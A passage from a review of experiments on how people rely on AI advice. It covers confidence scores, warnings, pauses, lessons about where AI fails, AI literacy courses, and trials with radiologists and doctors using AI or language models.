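Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each round, the person compares *v* with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference.

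At the start, *b* was about 0.6, so people took a reported confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, and they took the same report to mean about a 13% chance. To correct for reversed scores, people need a negative *w*. Among those who failed to learn this, *w* ended near zero, which means they had come to ignore the scores instead of reversing them.

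This suggests that a confidence score can be useful even if its numbers are wrong, as long as higher scores go with more right answers. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. The scores were so informative that a perfect learner would have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and their AUC was above 0.99. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs below 0.8. Participants also learned the truth immediately in every round. A patient who seldom finds out whether the chatbot was right is unlikely to discover that its "90% sure" answers are right only 60% of the time.

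### Warnings and accuracy figures

A warning is much simpler to provide than a confidence score. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with non-experts acting as doctors. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples with one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right about the other 50. Participants could check its advice by looking at the cells.

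In the first experiment, Vicente and Matute told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The first group misclassified 13% of the ten samples, the second 20% and the third 29%. The only reliable difference was between the first and third groups, and it appeared only in the second half of those samples. Whether the figure was stated as errors or as correct recommendations made no reliable difference. All three groups did about equally well on the samples that the AI got right, so the figure caused no visible under-reliance, but most of those samples were easy to classify without help.

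At the end, the uninformed students estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both other groups' estimates were further off, yet the uninformed students had followed the most bad advice. Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong evidently isn't enough to stop people from following its bad advice.

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. People who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the ten samples, while people who did not see it misclassified about 30%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and found almost no effect, with error rates of 32% with the warning and 35% without it. People who classified the same samples without AI made errors on 4% of them, so the bad advice caused most of the errors, and the warning prevented few of them.

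Vicente and Matute also asked people to continue without the AI. In the third experiment, the warned group misclassified 15% of the same kind of sample, the unwarned group 24%, and the group that had never had AI 6%. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had AI, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning limited how far people picked up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this is weak.

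None of the warnings described the samples that the AI got wrong, although one sentence could have described them all. Participants had to find the pattern themselves, and many kept following the AI's advice on those samples.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a planned trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, combines an accuracy figure with a confidence signal for each case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Fifty doctors in Pakistan will assess six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contain deliberate errors. Half of the doctors will also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal. Three language models will rate their confidence in each recommendation, and the signal will be red if their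 average is below the accuracy figure, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

The trial has not reported results and is registered as not yet enrolling. Its design will not show whether any benefit came from the accuracy figure or the colours. The three models may also detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, since models from different companies often fail on the same questions.

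### Pauses, hints and disclaimers

Designers can also make people think before they take an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways to do this, including making people wait for the AI's suggestion. The analysis included 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

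People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 64% of the time when they saw the suggestion and explanation in the usual way, and 48% of the time with the designs that made them think first. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals with the usual presentation and 27% with the other designs. People working without AI found it in 49%.

Across all the meals, however, people named the right ingredient about equally often with the usual design (56%) and with the others (57%). Since they did better with the other designs when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse with them when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The pause therefore reduced over-reliance but caused some under-reliance, so it is worthwhile mainly where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

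*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found the same trade-off when it compared three interventions directly. Its 400 participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. They answered first alone and then again after advice from GPT-4o. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance without the direct answer.

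The interventions generally reduced over-reliance, but people also made less use of good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions. Leaving out the direct answer made people better at keeping their own judgement when it was better than the advice, but they took considerably longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people viewed the advice less favourably with it. One difficulty is that the highlights mark words the model was uncertain about, and that uncertainty can be between two words with the same meaning.

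People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. In some conditions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. There were only two questions of each kind, so the disclaimer's success on the law questions may not extend to other questions.

### Which cues separate right answers from wrong ones

A disclaimer or a pause is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can only prompt people to use what they already know or can find out. Vicente and Matute's participants could see the cells, and people in the meal experiment could find the right ingredient about half the time without AI, so both groups had something to compare with the AI's advice. A patient who has no idea what a dangerous headache feels like has much less to compare it with, and a warning may only make them more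 hesitant about everything the chatbot says.

Accurate sources, visible contradictions and routes that cross walls are different because they give people evidence about a particular answer. A confidence score can do the same if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It is the only one of these cues that requires no checking, but the patient still has to decide what to do about a doubtful answer. A link to a reliable page on when a headache needs urgent care could help with that decision, if the patient opens it. A longer explanation from the chatbot would probably just make its first answer more convincing.

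## Experiments on training people to expect AI errors

A lesson given before people start using an AI can describe the cases the AI gets wrong, which Vicente and Matute's warnings did not do. The patient with the headache, for example, might learn that the chatbot often misses interactions between medicines. A general course would explain how chatbots work, why they make mistakes and how to question their answers. Researchers have tested both kinds of teaching.

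### Learning where an AI fails from examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested whether people can learn where an AI fails from a few well-chosen examples. Their method assumes that someone who sees how an AI does on one case will expect the same on similar cases, and will otherwise rely on the AI as they did before. Based on this assumption, a program repeatedly picks the example that would prevent the most further mistakes. If people learn this way and never apply a lesson to cases where it doesn't hold, the chosen examples achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the improvement possible with the best set.

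The researchers tried this with 50 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could let an AI answer instead. The workers went through the same four steps for each of nine examples:

1. They answered the question or handed it to the AI.
2. They saw the right answer, the AI's answer, and advice on whether to rely on the AI for such questions.
3. They saw two more examples, from either side of the region's edge, and the ten words most typical of the region.
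4. They wrote down a rule for when to use the AI.

Each participant then answered 15 new questions without feedback while their own rules stayed on the screen. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. The researchers had first examined a real model but found only a few small regions where it failed.

Even though the AI's errors followed clear rules, only 25 of the 50 workers wrote down the right ones. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

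Taught workers who had the right rules scored 63 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, while the other taught workers scored 54. The rules may not have caused the difference, because people who pay more attention may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Overall, the taught workers scored 58, the same as a group that had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

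People who knew the rules also didn't always follow them. When workers who knew the right rules handed a question to the AI, its answers scored only 53. The AI never made errors on its good topics, so someone who always followed the rules would have received right answers almost every time.

### Finding the regions automatically and putting them into words

Half of the learners couldn't describe the regions themselves, so the next version of the method described the regions for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this version to teach people when to rely on software that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads.

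The researchers first recorded how 25 people judged photographs without any lessons, alone and then with the AI's help. This showed how often they were right and when they chose to use the AI's answer. A program then turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photographs had similar numbers. A region is a group of photographs whose embeddings are close to that of one central photograph.

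The program looks for the region where a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve most on people's existing habits. For each possible region it adds up

gain = loss from people's usual choice − loss from following the instruction

over all the photographs in the region. It can't choose a region that is very small or very large, and a set share of the photographs must call for the same instruction. Once it has found the best region, it looks for the next one.

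This differs from teaching people a list of the AI's weak spots. If people already ignore the AI on foggy mornings, a lesson about fog doesn't help, even if the AI constantly fails then. Where people distrust an AI that is usually right, the lesson is to use it more.

A language model then writes the description from 15 examples inside the region and five outside. The program searches for a photograph outside the region that fits this first description well and one inside that fits it badly. The language model revises the description with these added to its examples. In one case, the region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather but not the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a busy city street at night that fitted the description, the language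 model added that the road was uncongested.

Each region becomes a short lesson. The learner judges a photograph from the region, with the option of using the AI's answer, and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description, the instruction, and how often people and the AI are right in that region. They can also look through more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

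### Better results on traffic lights but not on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. The first involved traffic lights and had about 50 people in each group. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions in various subjects with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
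|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, instructions on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and instructions on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points. People also spent less time on each photograph and pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often (26% of the time, compared with 17%). So the benefit didn't come from making people warier of the AI in general.

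It is less clear that the gain came from learning about the regions. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different method and learned whether they were right, but received no descriptions of regions. They reached 80.4%, which was not reliably better than the group with no lessons or clearly worse than the group with the full lessons. Some of the gain could therefore be due to practice with feedback.

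Everyone in both experiments, including the people who had no lessons, also saw a card with basic facts about the AI, which the researchers call the bare minimum that people should know. For the traffic lights, the card gave the AI's average accuracy (78%), people's average accuracy (72%) and the AI's accuracy on six kinds of photograph. The experiments therefore tested what lessons add to a short list of accuracy figures. Some of those figures would have been hard to use, because a person who could tell which kind of photograph they were looking at wouldn't need the AI. For example, the AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none.

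The lessons made no difference on the exam questions, probably because most people had no better answer than the AI's. Someone who gets 53% of the questions right without help should ignore the AI only on subjects where it scores below 53%. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations included a statement that it couldn't answer the question, so even people without lessons had some warning of errors.

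Showing the instructions on the screen without lessons seemed to lower accuracy on the exam questions from 75.0% to 69.8%, although this difference could be due to chance. It also added about six seconds to each answer. A correct rule may not help people much if they don't understand where it comes from or have no reason to believe it.

### Descriptions shown when they apply

People have to remember a lesson until they need it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, avoided this problem by showing each description of the AI's behavior only with the cases it covered. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what a satellite image shows, and identifying birds. In each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third had an AI, and a third had the AI and the descriptions.

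Everyone who had the AI's help was told it was 90% accurate. Each person judged 30 cases, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones. The other ten formed two groups of five, and the AI was right on only two cases in one group and one in the other. For the hotel reviews, these groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions stated the AI's accuracy for that kind of case or, for images, named the two categories it confused.

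Workers who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than workers without AI. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, on any of the three tasks, than workers who had the AI without descriptions. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The clearest effect was on two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People could tell them apart without help, but they did worse when they saw only the AI's answer. When they also saw the description, they did about as well as people without AI. The description helped here because it led people to use what they already knew.

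In the fake-review task, people did no better on the described cases than they did without the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions may not have given people enough to act on. Judging hotel reviews is very hard, and people without AI were right only 56% of the time. But each review was either genuine or fake, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. They may not have noticed this, or may not have trusted a rule that meant contradicting the AI without a reason they could see.

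The descriptions did not measurably change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and telling people what to do instead. For patients, that last recommendation is the hardest to follow. For example, the warning "This chatbot is often wrong about drug interactions" is more useful if it adds "ask a pharmacist".

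### Predicting errors without answering better

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the exam-question experiment had measured the wrong thing. A person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still use its answer because they have no better one, so their final answer can be wrong even though the lesson worked. The researchers therefore asked people only to predict whether the AI would fail.

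Twenty people looked at 20 of the exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it or were unsure. They then studied the automatically written descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people predicted the AI's failures more accurately the second time. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people. It was 20 percentage points for those without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 for those with it.

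The choice of participants and the study's design both weaken this evidence. The researchers had tried to recruit online workers, but a pilot with six of them produced nonsensical reasons and misunderstood instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may try harder than ordinary users to learn what a researcher they know has asked them to learn. Everyone also judged the same questions twice, and no group did so without a lesson in between, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look.

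The averages also hide some large losses. The table shows how often people correctly predicted what the AI would do on some of the subjects.

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| General facts about the world | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

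Each figure rests on very few questions, but the last two drops are large enough to take seriously. Stringham and colleagues found that almost all of the subjects on which people improved were named in the lesson. On the four subjects where people did worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. Similarly, a patient who learns that a chatbot is bad at "drug interactions" might start to doubt its advice about side effects, which may be reliable.

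Badly written descriptions may have added to the confusion. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic ways of finding failure regions by comparing the results with known regions. A language model scored each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The method Mozannar and colleagues used reached 3.25 at best, and descriptions that score 3 often omit something important. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better, scoring close to 4 for most of the models.

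### Why better models leave less to teach

Stringham and colleagues treated a region of school mathematics as worth teaching only if the model got at least one in three answers wrong there. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such regions, and the stronger GPT-4o had one. Anthropic's models of that time showed the same pattern, with four regions for Opus, the most capable, and seven each for Sonnet and Haiku.

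This is partly because, as a model improves, fewer groups of questions reach the cut-off of one error in three, even if the remaining errors still cluster. Researchers can lower the cut-off to find more groups, and Stringham and colleagues say this may be necessary for very accurate models. Researchers who do this also have to change what they teach people.

In Kelly and colleagues' visual tasks, for example, models failed too rarely to justify rejecting every answer at the earlier stakes of 4 and 16 cents, but often enough to justify a 1-cent check. For strong models, then, a useful failure region is usually one where people should check the answer. The lessons in these experiments, however, covered only whether to use the AI or ignore it.

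### A short lesson in AI literacy

General AI literacy courses don't depend on finding regions, so they should need less revision when a model changes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very short course with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of high school. Nineteen pupils read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good for. The full text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read, and the introduction took 0.9 minutes.

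The pupils then saw eight logic and mathematics puzzles, each with a real solution from GPT-4o. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use each one, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other answers. The table includes the sensitivity *d′*, a measure of how well pupils told right solutions from wrong ones, calculated from the group averages.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | *d′* |
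|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 |
| Full lesson | 63% | 49% | 0.37 |

Pupils who read the full lesson rejected significantly more right solutions. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If both differences are real, the lesson made pupils reject two or three right solutions for every wrong one it stopped them from accepting. The ratio would usually be worse in everyday use, because far more than half of a chatbot's answers are right.

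The experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. Based on the published averages, the lesson could have reduced acceptance of wrong solutions by as much as about 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as about 13. The researchers also excluded five pupils for reading the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which may have removed the least careful pupils from only one group.

Pupils could have noticed the mistakes by reading the solutions. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another, it gave a child an age that wasn't among the four listed in the puzzle, and 21 pupils accepted that. Pupils who rejected a wrong solution still had to find the right answer, and they did so in 22 of 69 cases. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 right answers.

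Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions, which Puppart and Aru take as evidence that quick thinking leads to over-reliance. But pupils who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of those, so thinking for longer seems to have gone with rejecting more advice of both kinds. The lesson didn't make pupils think for longer.

The pupils who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. They may already have known about its limitations. If so, the lesson mainly reminded them that ChatGPT makes mistakes, rather than helping them find any, much like the general warnings that Vicente and Matute tested.

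Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts worked better. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin told people that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before, and this significantly reduced over-reliance. In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI* (2023), Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. So brevity alone doesn't explain the failure in Estonia. Unlike a general list of limitations, Chiang and Yin's text also described a condition under which the AI gets worse.

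### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, spent longer on teaching and had pupils practise. Their two-hour workshop, for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The pupils then discussed typical problems in chatbot answers and worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a question for a chatbot, predicted whether the question would get a good answer, tried it, and judged the result. If necessary, they rewrote the question or continued the conversation.

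Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions contained the necessary details, and half left out something important, so the answer was likely to be vague or incomplete. The pupils didn't know that some questions were flawed. The analysis covered 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

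The biggest difference came after pupils had used one of the incomplete questions, when those who had attended the workshop asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and gave modestly better final answers.

They also used the incomplete questions less often, 51.5% of the time compared with 66.7%. For the complete questions, the figures were 74.4% and 79.2%. Pupils seem to have become warier mainly where it was justified, which Puppart and Aru's lesson failed to achieve. But the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question, so the evidence that pupils became more selective at this step is weak.

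The researchers couldn't assign pupils to the workshop at random. Whole classes went into one group or the other according to their timetables, so differences between classes or teachers may explain part of the result. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could also have made the groups less alike.

The outcome is also easier to change than the one in Estonia, because anyone can ask a follow-up question, while spotting an error in a logic puzzle takes some skill at logic. A follow-up question helps most when an answer is poor because the chatbot lacked information. If a patient didn't mention their other medicines, asking again with the full list may well produce better advice. A follow-up question is a much weaker check on an error that the model makes every time, such as the repeated failures Kelly and colleagues found. Clerc and colleagues did not teach people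 to check facts against other sources or to decide when not to use AI at all, and they did not test either skill.

### What people say they know about AI

AI literacy questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do, though they are much cheaper than experiments. In the French study, pupils' answers to questions about AI, such as whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, did not reliably predict how they used it or how well they did.

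Knowing more about AI may even make people overrate their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic problems from a law school admission test with an AI's help. They overestimated how many they had got right, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that a course would have the same effect, but it fits Rismani and colleagues' suggestion that people who feel they understand a tool become less watchful.

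Other correlations point the opposite way. Puppart and Aru cite work by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. This comparison measures how often clinicians followed the AI's advice, but not whether the recommendations rejected by the more familiar clinicians were wrong.

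### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Doctors can check an AI's advice against far more knowledge than pupils can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate AI output critically.

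The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

Other doctors, who didn't know each participant's group, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since only half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as the averages suggest.

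The trial shows that trained doctors were still vulnerable to an AI's errors. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors who had also all been trained in AI, so it can't show whether training helped either.

Excessive trust may also not explain all of the 11.6-point difference. A doctor who noticed a flawed recommendation still had to work out the diagnosis without help, while a doctor in the other group had a correct recommendation to use. A third group without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from bad advice and how much from not having good advice.

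Doctors with general AI training do better if they are also given a signal about which recommendations to doubt. The planned trial of accuracy figures and coloured signals at Lahore University of Management Sciences has since taken place, with 72 doctors who had all had about 20 hours of AI training. Three of the six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, again contained serious errors. Doctors who saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

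### Practice, alternatives and time

Practice may partly explain why some lessons worked better than others. Learners on the traffic-light task judged photographs and found out whether they and the AI were right. The French pupils predicted how well a question would work before they tried it. In Estonia, pupils only read, and they rejected more correct solutions without accepting measurably fewer wrong ones. But the short texts tested by Chiang and Yin, and by Morrill and Noetel, reduced over-reliance without practice, while lessons with practice made no difference on the exam questions. The studies also differ in the learners' ages, the tasks and the length of the teaching, and none of them compared reading with practice while keeping the content the same. More teaching doesn't guarantee success either, since the doctors were still susceptible to flawed advice after 20 hours.

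Whether people could act on their doubts may have mattered at least as much. They could look again at a woodpecker or ask the chatbot for the missing details, but on exam questions and logic puzzles, people who doubted the AI could often only guess. A course for patients would therefore need to teach where to get a second opinion as well as when to seek one. For example, a patient can follow the rule "If the chatbot tells you to wait, call the nurse line" without knowing anything about headaches.

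Almost nothing is known about how long these effects last. The longest delay that any of these studies reports between a lesson and a test is two days, in the study by Clerc and colleagues, who call for longer studies of whether the effects persist. The lessons on traffic lights, exam questions and logic puzzles came immediately before the test. Cabrera and colleagues kept their descriptions on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them.

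Remembering a lesson for a long time isn't always good, because an update to the AI can make the lesson wrong. The habit of asking what information the chatbot lacks should remain useful with the next model. But anyone who teaches failure regions has to keep testing the AI and tell people when a region is no longer weak. None of these experiments tested whether people can unlearn a failure region.

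## Experiments with doctors, lawyers and finance professionals

In experiments, professionals often fail to benefit from good AI advice, and bad advice misleads many of them, even though they can compare what the AI says with their own training. A doctor may know no more than a patient about when AI fails, but might not need to, since a doctor can recognise a wrong diagnosis without knowing which mistakes the AI tends to make.

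### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the diagnoses of five experienced chest specialists as correct.

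The radiologists knew far more about this AI than most patients know about a chatbot. Before they began, they read how accurate it was for various conditions and how it compared with other radiologists, learned that it used only the X-ray, and saw its output for 50 example patients. The AI's probabilities also indicated its confidence in each case. The radiologists got no feedback on their own diagnoses. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

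The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for confidence, was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its judgement and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' diagnoses.

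Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI also helped radiologists when they were unsure, but made them do worse when they were already confident that a condition was absent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own opinion. Let *q* be the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's output and *p* the probability afterwards. Let *E* be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Then

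log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* log *E* + *d* log[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

For a radiologist who uses the information perfectly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *E* includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

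The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides that it is harmless, and puts the probability at 5%. The AI reports 30%, perhaps because of the same shadow. Because 30% is well above 10%, the report looks like new evidence of disease, with an *E* of about 3.9. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to almost 10%, though part of the rise comes from *d*, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. If the AI's estimate was based only on the shadow, the probability should have stayed at 5%.

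In this example, giving the AI's evidence too little weight reduces the error from counting the shadow twice. If the radiologist gave it full weight and still double-counted, the estimate would rise to 22%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their diagnoses worse. They would need to know how much its output adds to what they have already seen, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. The radiologists in the experiment had learned that the AI used only the X-ray, but apparently did not take this into account.

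Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone. One limit of the study is that its AI dates from 2019. Another is that "right" means agreement with the five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The neglect may not be limited to radiologists, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations.

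Another experiment with X-rays shows why doctors' errors are unlikely to be independent of the AI's. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, even when they had not seen its answer. Those cases were probably harder for both the doctors and the AI. Doctors' own knowledge may therefore be less reliable when they need it to correct the AI.

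### Knowing one's own error rate

Only 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for differences between those who improved and those who didn't. He compared each radiologist's diagnoses with the specialists' on 15 findings, many of them rarely present. By this measure, the radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it.

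Less accurate radiologists unsurprisingly gained more from AI, since they had more errors to correct. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this match was associated with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the average gain from AI.

This fits the earlier rule of following whoever is more likely to be right. A doctor who is right 80% of the time but feels 95% sure will reject good advice, even if they know the AI's record well. Knowing their own error rate may help doctors as much as knowing the AI's.

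The evidence is only suggestive. Martin measured radiologists' traits and gains on different patients, which avoids a common source of false correlations, but he did not experimentally change anyone's confidence. The link also became too weak to distinguish from chance when he used another common measure of calibration.

### A biased model with explanations

The doctors in the radiology experiment made poor use of a good AI. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, tested whether clinicians would notice a bad one. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

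The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed three patients with a standard AI model and three with a systematically biased one, such as one that tended to diagnose heart failure in people with a high body mass index. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. They received no feedback.

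| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which could have shown clinicians that the model was biased. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Medical training did not make the clinicians good at recognising an irrelevant explanation.

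Without explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. If a hospital's AI behaved like the standard model for some patients and like the biased one for others, it would improve average accuracy only if the first group was at least about four times as large as the second.

Explanations can also add little when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not reliable. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the gain from the AI's prediction.

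### Doctors with language models

Doctors can ask language models questions, and the answers are closer to a colleague's opinion than to a list of probabilities. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

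Doctors therefore gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it diagnosed better alone than they did. They may have rejected its good advice, and they may also have written less useful prompts than the researchers did when they tested GPT-4 alone.

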